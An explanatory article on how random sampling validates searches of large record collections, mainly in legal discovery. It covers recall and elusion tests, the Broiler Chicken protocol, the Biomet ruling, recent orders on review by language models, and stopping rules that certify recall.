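# Finding Rare Critical Items in Vast Records: What Sampling Can and Cannot Assure

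## What a random sample can say about records nobody has read

Many organisations keep more records than their staff can read. A company facing a lawsuit may hold millions of emails and must find those relevant to the dispute and give them to the other side, a process lawyers call discovery. Auditors have the same problem with ledgers, as do companies that run AI chatbots with their logs of hundreds of millions of conversations and transcripts of tests of their models. All of them search with software. Because software misses things, someone then reads a random sample of the records the search did not select and reports what they found.

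A random sample can show, with modest effort, that a search found most of the relevant records. For simple arithmetic reasons, it is much worse at ruling out a missed critical item, meaning a record whose discovery would change a decision by itself, such as a decisive email or a conversation that precedes grave harm.

### Recall, precision and the discard pile

In an invented example, a company has 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 are relevant to a lawsuit. Prevalence (lawyers also say "richness") is the share of records in a collection that are of the kind sought, here 1%. The company's lawyers run a search that picks out 1,600 emails, and 800 of those are relevant. Recall is the share of all the sought records that the search found, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the records picked out that are of the kind sought, here 800 out of 1,600, or 50%.

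The other 200 relevant emails are false negatives, which are relevant records that the search missed. They are among the 98,400 emails that the lawyers have set aside as not relevant and will never open. These 98,400 emails are the discard pile, which lawyers call the "null set". The elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that is relevant, here 200 in 98,400, or about 0.2%.

The search might be a list of keywords or technology-assisted review, in which software learns from human decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. An AI company would more likely use a screen, which is a program or model that it runs over every record to flag those that deserve a closer look. The definitions apply in the same way to all three.

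In a real search, nobody knows beforehand that there are 1,000 relevant emails or that the search missed 200 of them. Precision is easy to measure, since the lawyers read what the search returned. Recall also depends on how many relevant emails are in the discard pile, which the lawyers did not read. They usually estimate that number with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample from the pile. In this example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about six relevant emails, which scales up to roughly 200 in the whole pile. Since the search found 800, the estimated recall is about 80%.

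A low elusion rate, such as 0.2%, means very little on its own. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, illustrate this with a review that labels every document irrelevant. If prevalence is 1%, that review has an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero. The rate becomes informative only after a reviewer multiplies it by the number of documents labeled irrelevant and compares the result with the number of relevant documents found.

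### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how well document searches worked in a real lawsuit. In the late 1970s San Francisco sued the engineering contractors who had built the Bay Area's rail system, and the defence made just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, searchable with an IBM program called STAIRS. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers graded the results, and searching continued until the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that more than 75% of the relevant documents had been found.

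The researchers then looked for what the searches had missed. Across the 40 requests for which they calculated results, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%.

The 20% figure is an upper limit on the share of relevant documents the lawyers found, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the database that they expected to be rich in missed documents. They didn't count missed documents anywhere else. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a sample from the whole database would have had to be unmanageably large to yield a usable estimate. They wrote that they might not have found even half of what the lawyers missed.

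The searches missed relevant documents mostly because of vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and some proper names. People criticising others used the word "accident", but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that brought up further relevant documents. Keyword searches are especially likely to miss critical items, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid the obvious words.

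The lawyers set a stricter standard for the documents they graded "vital", saying they needed all of them. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the searches found an average of 48.2% of the vital documents, give or take 14.8 percentage points. But for 13 of the requests, no vital document appeared in either the search results or the researchers' samples. Either none existed, or both the searches and the samples had missed them. Blair left those requests out, which favored the software. Scoring them as zero would have lowered the average to 32.6%, so the estimate for the most important documents changed by about a third depending on what one assumed about records nobody had seen.

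Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, explained why experienced lawyers were so wrong about their own case. He used an idea from the information scientist Don Swanson, who called it the "fallacy of abundance". In a large collection, almost any sensible query returns something useful. A searcher who finds many useful documents therefore feels that the search has worked, but cannot tell from them how many others it missed.

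Later tests mostly supported this. Grossman and Cormack report that in trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keyword searches averaged 22% recall in 2007 and 24% in 2008, though a 2006 round had given 57%. A federal court in Florida wrote in 2007 that it was common sense to use sampling and other quality checks on keyword searches.

### When the sample comes back empty

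Suppose the lawyers in the invented company read 3,000 emails from the discard pile and find nothing relevant at all. What have they learned?

Let p be the true elusion rate. A single email drawn at random is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, and n emails drawn at random are all irrelevant with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, an empty sample would be a freak event. The convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce an empty sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore the solution of

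(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3 divided by n. This is the zero-finding bound, the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing in a sample of n records. For a sample of 3,000 records, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

Even a rate as low as one record in 1,000 could mean about 98 relevant emails in the invented discard pile, or 100,000 in a pile of 100 million records. As long as the sample is a small part of the pile, the formula doesn't depend on the pile's size. Reading 3,000 records therefore supports the same rate for a large pile as for a small one, but the number of relevant records that could have been missed grows in proportion to the pile. Supporting a rate one-tenth as high requires reading ten times as many records.

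Published bounds sometimes differ slightly from the rule of 3 divided by n. For a sample of 1,600 records that contains none of the items sought, the rule gives 0.19%, but Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%. They use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two sides and so raises the 3 to about 3.7.

Their best example is cancer diagnoses in Canada, where about 617 of 38 million people are diagnosed on a given day. If a survey asked 2,400 randomly chosen Canadians whether they had been diagnosed that day, almost certainly nobody would say yes. That result would be strong evidence that fewer than 57,000 people were diagnosed, but it would not show that the number was 600 rather than 6 or 50,000.

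Samples of about 2,400 documents are common in legal work because a sample that size estimates any percentage to within 2 points. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe the profession's "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. The 2-point margin is a poor reason to choose that size, because it is fine around 50% but twice the prevalence when only 1% of documents are relevant. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within 5 points takes a simple random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which at 1% prevalence means reading 38,500 documents. By the same arithmetic, if one record in a million were relevant, it would mean reading 385 million.

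### When the question is about particular records

A bound on the rate of critical items is useful to someone who cares about the rate, but a lawyer worried about one decisive email wants to know whether the sample will include that email if it is in the records.

Let the discard pile hold N records, K of them critical, and let the readers take a random fraction f of the pile. Each critical item has a chance f of landing in the sample and 1 − f of staying out. All K stay out with probability (1 − f)^K, so the chance of seeing at least one is

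1 − (1 − f)^K

The formula is exact when K is 1. For larger K it is very close when the pile is large, because drawing one record barely changes the odds for the next. Setting the chance to 95% and solving for f gives the share of the pile that somebody must read. The last column below applies the formula to the invented company, where 3,000 emails are about 3% of the discard pile.

| Critical items in the pile (K) | Share to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Chance that 3,000 emails out of 98,400 include at least one |
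|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 46% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |

If the pile contains only one critical item, a reviewer has to read 95% of the records to have a 95% chance of finding it. The bottom row restates the zero-finding bound. A sample of 3,000 will reliably include at least one critical item only if the pile of 98,400 contains about 100 of them, or about 1 in 1,000. Both calculations follow the same rule of thumb, which is that a sample reliably includes a kind of record only if you would expect it to contain about three or more of them.

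Scale makes this worse. Reading 3,000 records out of 100 million gives a single critical item about one chance in 33,000 of turning up.

The table also covers the easier of two tasks, finding at least one of K critical items. The probability of finding all of them is roughly f^K, so a 95% chance of finding all five requires reading 99% of the pile. Sometimes one is enough, because it can lead to others. Blair and Maron once started from the phrase "trap correction" and discovered that other documents called the same device the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". That led them to its inventor, whose own papers used yet another name, and then to tests in another city under still another. They searched for more than 40 hours and stopped because they ran out of time. Following leads is a good way to find records, but it isn't random sampling, and the formulas above don't account for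 it.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If reviewers drew many samples in the same way and calculated a range from each, about 19 in 20 of those ranges would contain the true value. People often misread the figure as "we are 95% sure that we missed nothing important". But it applies whether the search was good or terrible, so reviewers can have high confidence that recall was 20%. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for lawyers who check document searches, says that a confidence level "is not a measure of the quality of a review".

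The calculation also counts every record equally, regardless of its importance. Two searches of the invented collection could both have 80% recall, with the first missing 200 near-identical meeting notices and the second missing 199 notices and the email in which an executive orders a cover-up. Recall, elusion rate and confidence level would be the same for both, even though the email missed by the second search could decide the case.

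Grossman and Cormack doubt that important records resemble the others. If they are right, a search that finds most relevant records may still miss the critical ones. In a typical matter, they write, perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents are much alike and possibly of marginal importance, while a minority look different and matter a great deal. They call a review deficient if it systematically leaves out that minority, whatever its recall. They recommend also searching the discard pile for any important documents someone can imagine being there, and they compare this to the way auditors choose what to inspect. These searches depend on good guesses and yield no percentage, but for finding a handful of critical items they are a better use of a day than reading another few hundred random emails. The Future Society/IEEE guide also says that at extremely low prevalence there may be no practical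 sample size that gives a useful estimate, and reviewers must then look for other kinds of evidence.

### Three assumptions behind every figure

All of these numbers, including the discouraging ones, depend on a complete sampling frame, a random draw, and a reader who recognises the item on sight.

The sampling frame is the set of records from which a sample can be drawn, and sampling cannot find what lies outside it. A phone that nobody collected is outside the frame, and so is a log that the company deleted last year. In their model procedure for checking a legal review, Grossman and Cormack assume that somebody has already established that the collection is complete. The frame may also shrink less obviously, as when a company cuts its collection down with keywords, runs technology-assisted review on the remainder, and then tests only the documents that the software discarded. That test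 cannot sample any document that the keywords excluded. If the keywords, the software and the human reviewers each catch 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process catches 34%, and a sample of the documents that the software discarded can reveal only the losses at that stage.

In the formulas above, a random draw gives every record in the frame the same chance of selection. Unequal chances are fine if the sampler knows them and corrects for them, but they can make the results misleading if nobody notices them. Suppose the decisive email has an encrypted attachment, and the person drawing the sample replaces any file that won't open with the next one on the list. That email then has no chance of selection, even in a larger sample.

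The assumption that reviewers will recognise a critical item when they see it is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, at most about 70% of those one team marks relevant are also marked relevant by the other. They attribute this to relevance being a matter of judgement, not necessarily to an error by either team. Critical items may be easier to spot than ordinary relevant documents, and some are unmistakable. Others mean nothing unless read alongside a second record, such as the minutes of a meeting where everybody already knew why they were there.

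A recent experiment shows how the check can miss a recognition failure. Redgrave LLP, an American law firm, ran competing reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. In one review, 24 people worked with software that learned from their decisions. *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's 2026 commentary on the study, reports that the standard sample of the discard pile contained nothing relevant and that the tool reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the entire collection without knowing how the reviewers had marked it, and estimated recall at 64%. Both figures were correct for the records they covered. The firm explains, in a passage reprinted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, that reviewers had opened relevant documents and marked them irrelevant. Those documents were therefore not in the software's discard pile, and the standard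 sample was drawn only from that pile.

The expert was fallible too. He had marked 73 of his 1,000 sampled documents relevant. After seeing an AI tool's reasoning about documents he had rejected, he changed his mind on ten, which suggests his first reading had caught 73 of at least 83 relevant documents, or at most about 88%. Cameron points out that nobody can tell from the study whether the AI corrected his mistakes or persuaded him to abandon correct judgments.

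If a reader recognises a critical item with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − f × r)^K. With r at 70%, finding none in a sample of 3,000 rules out only rates above about 1 in 700, instead of 1 in 1,000. When there is only one critical item, the chance is f × r. A reader who recognises critical items 88% of the time has an 88% chance of catching the one critical email even after reading all 98,400 in the discard pile, so no sample can reach 95% at that level of skill.

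## The Broiler Chicken protocol: testing a legal document review with a sample

The Broiler Chicken protocol includes a test that can find relevant documents an elusion test cannot, such as one that a reviewer opened and wrongly marked irrelevant. The test comes from Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, an American case in which chicken buyers accused producers of fixing prices. Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, wrote it as the court's special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case for the judge.

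The order applied to every party that had to hand over documents, whether it used software or had people read everything. Once a party believed it had found substantially all the relevant documents, it had to check this with a sample of 3,000 documents.

### Three piles and a blind reader

The party divides its documents into three piles: those that reviewers marked relevant, those that reviewers marked irrelevant, and a discard pile that the software excluded and nobody read. It draws 500 documents at random from each of the first two piles and 2,000 from the discard pile. If reviewers read every document, there is no discard pile, and the party draws 2,500 from those they marked irrelevant.

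A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 documents, mixed together, without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone marked it before. A lawyer who knew that colleagues had already rejected every document in the batch might be inclined to agree with them.

The lawyer's decisions give an estimate for each pile:

relevant documents in the pile ≈ size of the pile × relevant documents in the sample ÷ size of the sample

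Recall is the estimate for the first pile divided by the sum of the estimates for all three. Douglas Forrest, a discovery consultant, made up an example with the same sample sizes for ACEDS's article on the "elusion illusion".

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
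| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Discard pile | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Estimated recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. An elusion test of the same review would count all 250,000 documents in the first pile as relevant, add the 80,000 from the discard pile, and give a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. It would leave out the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

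Forrest's hypothetical reviewers are unusually bad, since 40% of the documents they rejected were relevant. But he also cites a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues that found gaps nearly as large in a real review of 169,000 documents. In one comparison, the elusion method estimated recall at 94% and the three-pile method at 65%. In another, the estimates were 91% and 55%. Grossman was testing her own design, but the direction of the gap follows from the arithmetic, because wrongly accepting documents and wrongly rejecting them both inflate the elusion method's estimate.

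Relativity, which makes widely used review software, tells users in its help page *Review validation statistics* that "Validation does not check for human error" and recommends separate checks on reviewers. The software does guard against reviewers improving the result by skipping difficult files, because the elusion calculation counts any skipped document in the sample as relevant. Gilbert's order also required a party to disclose any documents it had been unable to open, for instance because of encryption.

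### What the order says about the missed documents

Under Gilbert's order, the recall figure "shall not be dispositive". Recall of 70% to 80% is a good sign, but a review can score that well and still be inadequate. The two sides must also consider the "novelty and materiality" of the relevant documents the sample found in the second and third piles, so the reviewing party gives its opponent copies of them, except any protected by legal privilege. If the samples suggest that many important, non-repetitive documents remain, the party must continue its review and may have to repeat the test. If the sides could not agree, Grossman decided, and either side could appeal to the court.

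The test is much more useful when the lawyers look at the missed documents as well as the percentage, but the sample size limits what they can learn. In Forrest's example, each document sampled from the discard pile represents 2,000 documents. The sample would have a 95% chance of including a particular kind of document only if the pile held about 6,000 of them. So the lawyers might discover that the review had overlooked a whole subject, such as one department's pricing reports, but they would almost never discover that it had overlooked a single email.

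### Five decisive documents in a published example

A review can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall if few documents are relevant to begin with. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, Lilith Bat-Leah of the legal services company Epiq imagines a reader who samples 383 documents from a discard pile of 100,000 and finds five relevant ones. With 95% confidence, between 0.4% and 3% of the pile is relevant, so the review missed 400 to 3,000 relevant documents.

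With the same sample and the same elusion rate, the recall estimate depends on how many relevant documents the review found. It would be between 91% and 99% if the review had found 30,000, between 57% and 91% if it had found 4,000, and between 12% and 50% if it had found 400.

Bat-Leah then designs a better test for the case where the review found 4,000 relevant documents. To show that recall is at least 75%, the party must show that it missed no more than 1,333 relevant documents, or 1.33% of the discard pile. She calculates that a sample of 1,078 is enough if it contains no more than seven relevant documents. Her example sample contains three. The range for the elusion rate is 0.06% to 0.81%, so the review missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

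This is a good result, and most lawyers would be happy to defend it. Now add five decisive documents to the pile, any of which would settle the case. The sample covers 1.078% of the pile, so the chance that it contains at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − 0.01078)^5 ≈ 5%

The other 95% of the time, the reader finds the same three ordinary documents and the party reports the same recall. The five added documents hardly change the true recall either. If the review had otherwise missed 278 documents, the sample's best estimate, they would lower recall from 93.5% to 93.4%. eDiscovery Science (2016) lists this insensitivity to rare "smoking guns" among the usual objections to recall as a measure.

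Enlarging the sample improves the odds slowly. Reading 10,780 documents instead of 1,078 would raise the chance of seeing one of the five to about 43%. In Forrest's much bigger discard pile, the 2,000-document sample that the *Broiler Chicken* test requires would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of five decisive documents. If one did turn up, the formula would count it like any other relevant document. The lawyers would have to notice its importance themselves, which is a good reason for the order to require that they look.

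### Why the range for recall is so wide

Bat-Leah's reader went through more than 1,000 documents and could still only place recall between 83% and 99%. The range is wide because the estimate of what the review missed depends on only three relevant documents in the sample. Each represents about 93 documents in the pile, so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes the estimate noticeably.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, shows that a small sample can greatly overstate recall. In his example, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 25%. An evaluator who reads 100 documents from each group will find, on average, three relevant ones among those left behind. But about one time in 20 the evaluator will find none there and estimate recall at 100%. If the evaluator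 finds just one, the estimate will be around 50%. The average estimate over all possible samples is 31%, which is still higher than true recall.

Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, since that improves their chance of finding nothing wrong. A confidence interval removes most of that advantage, because a small sample produces a wide interval.

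Webber compared several methods of calculating the interval and found that the one then in common use, which assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, often produced intervals that were too narrow. He recommends working out which numbers of relevant documents are plausible in each group, given the samples. A computer then draws many pairs of these numbers at random and calculates recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

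Even a correctly calculated range accounts only for the chance involved in picking the sample. Bat-Leah's range of 83% to 99% also assumes that the reviewers and the person who read the sample marked every document they read correctly. The *Broiler Chicken* test does not assume that the reviewers were correct, but it calls for a single estimate of recall with no range. A candid party would report both the three-pile estimate and a range.

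### How errors multiply, and the confusion in *In re Biomet*

Losses compound from stage to stage. If a keyword search catches 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds only 49%. Grossman and Cormack call the keyword search's 70% "search-term recall" and the final 49% "end-to-end recall", and they complain that lawyers often present the first as if it were the second.

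Reviewers who recognise 70% of the relevant documents are doing well. In one study that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. In another it averaged 50%. Two competent experts agree on only about 70% of relevant documents, so a careful review will often score around 70% when an independent expert checks it blind. This is why the *Broiler Chicken* order treats 70% to 80% as a sign of good work.

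The same review can have much lower recall when a different expert judges which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack imagine a party that takes one expert's decisions and changes 30% of the "relevant" labels to "irrelevant". The result would have 70% recall measured against that expert's decisions, but at most 49% against an independent expert's.

They illustrate the confusion with *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, which Judge Robert Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana decided in April 2013. Hundreds of plaintiffs had sued Biomet, which made hip implants. The company started with 19.5 million documents and attachments, used keywords to cut them to 3.9 million, and removed duplicates to leave 2.5 million. It applied technology-assisted review only to those 2.5 million. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again and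 run the software on all 19.5 million.

Biomet had sampled the documents that the keywords left out and estimated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were relevant. Miller concluded that running the software on everything would turn up "a comparatively modest number of documents". He refused the request unless the plaintiffs paid for it.

About 1% of the 15.6 million documents the keywords left out were relevant, compared with only about 2% of the original collection. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013), a blog post by a company that sold competing services, used the court's figures to calculate that the keywords had missed between 85,800 and 207,480 relevant documents, out of a total between 267,150 and 481,650. The keywords' recall was therefore between 22% and 82%.

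Backstop LLP reached those extremes by pairing the highest estimate of one quantity with the lowest estimate of the other, which exaggerates the uncertainty. The midpoints of Biomet's ranges give a fairer central estimate of about 147,000 missed documents out of 374,000, or a recall of 61%, close to Grossman and Cormack's 60%.

But 60% was the recall of the keywords alone. The software and the reviewers still had to find the relevant documents among those the keywords had selected, and Miller's order contains no measurement of how well they did. The plaintiffs mentioned a figure of 75% for such software, which Miller traced to a proposal by the defendants in a Virginia case. If Biomet's software had achieved 75%, the review would have found about 45% of the relevant documents, before any mistakes by the reviewers.

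Miller might well have made the same decision with the right numbers. Starting over would have cost Biomet low seven figures, and he was deciding whether its search was adequate, not which method was best. But he was weighing the cost against the likely benefit, and about 147,000 relevant documents is a much larger benefit than he had in mind.

In the 2020 version of their test, Grossman and Cormack deal with this problem by adding a fourth sample of 1,600 documents from those the keywords excluded. They also advise against using keywords before software if a party can avoid it. When keywords, software and reviewers each catch 85% of the relevant documents they receive, end-to-end recall is 61%, compared with 72% without the keywords.

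The original *Broiler Chicken* test has no fourth sample because the order defines the collection as whatever remains after keywords and other filters. The plaintiffs could instead challenge the keywords by proposing a limited number of employees whose email would skip the keyword filter. They could also suggest new search terms after the first documents arrived, citing particular documents to support the request. The chance to suggest new terms was probably more useful for finding a decisive email than any of the samples, since the plaintiffs could use what they learned from one document to look for others.

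### A reasonable search is enough

Lawyers who defend these tests argue that the law doesn't require anyone to find every decisive document, not that a sample would find them all. A party in an American federal court must make a reasonable search, and the court weighs the likely benefit of further searching against its burden and cost. A law firm's comment on *Biomet* in the National Law Review describes the standard as "reasonableness and proportionality, not perfection", though the firm also warns parties not to rely on the kind of comparison that persuaded Miller.

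In *Biomet*, Miller considered the needs of hundreds of plaintiffs, the very large sum at stake and the importance of the issues, but still found that the benefit of starting over did not justify the cost. Biomet had already spent about $1.07 million on discovery and expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total.

There are good reasons for this standard. At an assumed 50 documents an hour, one person would need 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years, to read the discard pile in Forrest's example. The 3,000-document sample would take 60 hours and would be enough to expose a review with 37% recall, the sort of failure that damages cases generally. Reading everything would not guarantee success either, because human reviewers often miss relevant documents. Some defenders add that missed documents mostly repeat what the other side already has.

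The tests show reasonably well whether a party searched thoroughly enough for the case to go ahead, which is what courts ask. But a party can pass even if it discarded the one email that would have changed the outcome, and the opponent bears that risk. Rules that guarantee a minimum recall do not remove that risk, because they also count every relevant document equally.

### Recent orders, and reviews by language models

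Judges have become less willing to accept an elusion test alone. According to ACEDS, a California court rejected one in 2024 in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, and required the *Broiler Chicken* samples instead. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a similar ruling from April 2025 in a New Jersey case about insulin prices. Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted its test to exclude documents that had gone through quality control. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was concerned that this would make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable", and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* procedure. Singh accepted the company's aim of at least 70% recall, but declined to decide in advance when it could stop reviewing.

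Other parties now agree to the procedure without a ruling. In an antitrust case against the health-cost company Zelis and several insurers, lawyers for both sides submitted an agreed version to a Massachusetts federal court with their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The lawyers wrote that "perfection is neither required nor possible", and their version uses smaller samples of 400, 400 and 1,200 documents. If the discard sample of 1,200 contained nothing relevant, the zero-finding bound would be 0.25%, compared with 0.15% for the 2,000 in the original.

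The Zelis agreement also gives recall more weight. Like the original, it states that recall alone does not determine whether a review is adequate and that the lawyers must consider the nature of the missed documents. But a later paragraph makes a review with 70% recall presumptively valid and allows it to stop. Anyone worried about an important missed document would then have to overcome that presumption with whatever a sample of 2,000 documents happened to reveal. As in the original, the samples come only from documents that matched the search terms, although the two sides must discuss new terms if documents from elsewhere show that the agreed terms are failing.

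The use of language models has raised the question of how much of this testing the other side gets to see. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* covers an order of 30 June 2026 in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its documents to 204,444. A language model then decided which of those were relevant from written instructions, without training examples, and people checked samples from each category the model produced. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who first approved technology-assisted review in 2012, and his colleague Reema Holz describe the order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role, though the plaintiffs never objected to its use.

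The plaintiffs did ask for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rates, and for the number of human reviewers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that her order required them to first show a specific deficiency in the documents LinkedIn had handed over. The plaintiffs therefore had to trust LinkedIn's sampling and validation without seeing the results, even though a New York Law Journal column, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), argues that these checks were part of what made LinkedIn's use of the model defensible.

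A review like LinkedIn's is easier to test in one respect, because the model makes every decision and there is no separate pile of documents that people read and rejected. A sample of the model's rejects covers the errors that an ordinary elusion test misses, as long as the people reading the sample are reliable. The sample still leaves out everything that the search strings removed.

Beeler's order does not bind other courts, and lawyers can agree to more disclosure at the start of a case. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points to *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the two sides agreed on separate rules for review by generative AI. The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger describes an agreement that requires reports of recall and precision, a trigger tied to the elusion rate, checks for hallucination, and controls on combining search methods whose losses would add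 up. Its samples must have a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which again means about 2,400 documents. That margin is just as coarse for rare documents when a language model does the reviewing.

Courts have ruled differently when the parties have no agreement. Two days after Beeler's order, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a sample of irrelevant documents from its software's training set. DISCO, which sells review software, attributes the difference partly to the FTC's specific challenge to the software's results. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, according to ComplexDiscovery.

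A plaintiff who needs to show a specific deficiency has to look for signs of missing documents in the ones the company handed over. Forrest, writing for ACEDS, suggests using AI to look for unexplained gaps in the dates, people who sent relevant emails but whose own files nobody searched, and reports that other documents mention but the company never produced. An email that refers to "my earlier memo" can show that a particular document is missing, however large the collection, and a lawyer can then ask for that memo specifically.

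## Stopping rules that certify recall, and what a higher target costs

The *Broiler Chicken* test comes after the search, so a party that fails it has to search again. With a stopping rule, the party measures recall during the review and stops only once recall has very probably reached a preset target. The best of these rules have a mathematical guarantee that holds however bad the search software is.

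These stopping rules suit a widely used kind of technology-assisted review in which software ranks the unread documents, people read the top-ranked ones, and the software learns from their decisions and re-ranks the rest. The cycle could continue until people had read everything. Relevant documents turn up quickly at first and then become scarce, and it is hard to know when to stop.

### Hiding ten relevant documents

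In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), Cormack and Grossman proposed a simple stopping rule. Before the search starts, a reviewer reads randomly chosen documents until they have found ten relevant ones. These ten stay in the collection but are not identified to the software or anyone steering it. The review ends when the search has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman proved that at least 95% of such reviews will reach 70% recall.

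To see why, put all the relevant documents in a line, in the order in which the search would reach them if it never stopped. The hidden documents sit at random places along the line, and the review ends at whichever comes last. Recall at that moment can be below some level t only if every hidden document lies within the first fraction t of the line. Each one has a chance t of lying there, so with r hidden documents

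chance of stopping with recall below t ≤ t^r

For a target of 80%, 14 hidden documents are enough, because 0.8^14 is about 4.4%, just under the conventional 5% limit. With 13, the chance would be 5.5%. The guarantee is the same for a poor search, but a poor search takes longer to reach the last hidden document.

| Recall certified at 95% confidence | Relevant documents to hide | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
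|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

Cormack and Grossman's ten documents really certify about 74%, because their proof used an approximation that was more cautious than it needed to be.

The second column follows the zero-finding bound, except that the sample now consists of relevant documents. Each value is roughly 3 divided by the share of relevant documents that the review may miss. At 1% prevalence, it takes about 100 random documents to find each hidden document.

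A higher recall target also requires more reading. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues simulated reviews of 94 collections, mostly from medical literature reviews. They calculated how much people would have to read if an observer who knew which documents were relevant stopped a standard ranking program as soon as it reached the target. On average, people had to read 22% of the documents to reach 95% recall and 42% to reach 100%. Finding the last 5% of the relevant documents therefore nearly doubled the reading, and these figures exclude any work needed to prove that the target had been reached.

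### Letting a few hidden documents go

A review that has to find every hidden document can't stop until it finds the hardest one, which may be atypical or marked relevant by mistake. The review also tends to overshoot its recall target. With 14 hidden documents and a target of 80%, average recall at the stopping point is 14/15, or 93%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that a litigant required to hand over 80% of its relevant documents is no happier to hand over 90%.

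Their quantile rule lets some of the hidden documents stay unfound. The reviewers hide r relevant documents and stop when the search has found j of them, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

P(a search with recall t has found fewer than j of the r) ≥ 95%

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, which also describes coin tosses. For an 80% target, the search must find 14 of 14 hidden documents, 21 of 22, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. All four give the same assurance that recall is at least 80%, but larger samples let the search stop earlier. With 158 hidden documents, average recall at the stopping point is about 85%.

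Lewis and colleagues tried this on about 160,000 Reuters news stories, with nine topics and 100 random hidden sets of each size. On one topic, with the unluckiest hidden set of 14 documents, the review ran for 759 of a possible 805 batches and required 152,324 document readings, nearly the whole collection. The worst-case number of readings for that topic was lowest with hidden sets of 129 documents. They conclude that a larger hidden sample usually saves money overall.

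The exception was stories about Algeria, which made up 0.24% of the collection. Finding each document to hide meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the search found every relevant story within 6,400 documents anyway, so the smallest sample required the least reading overall. Of the topics discussed, this is most like a search for something rare.

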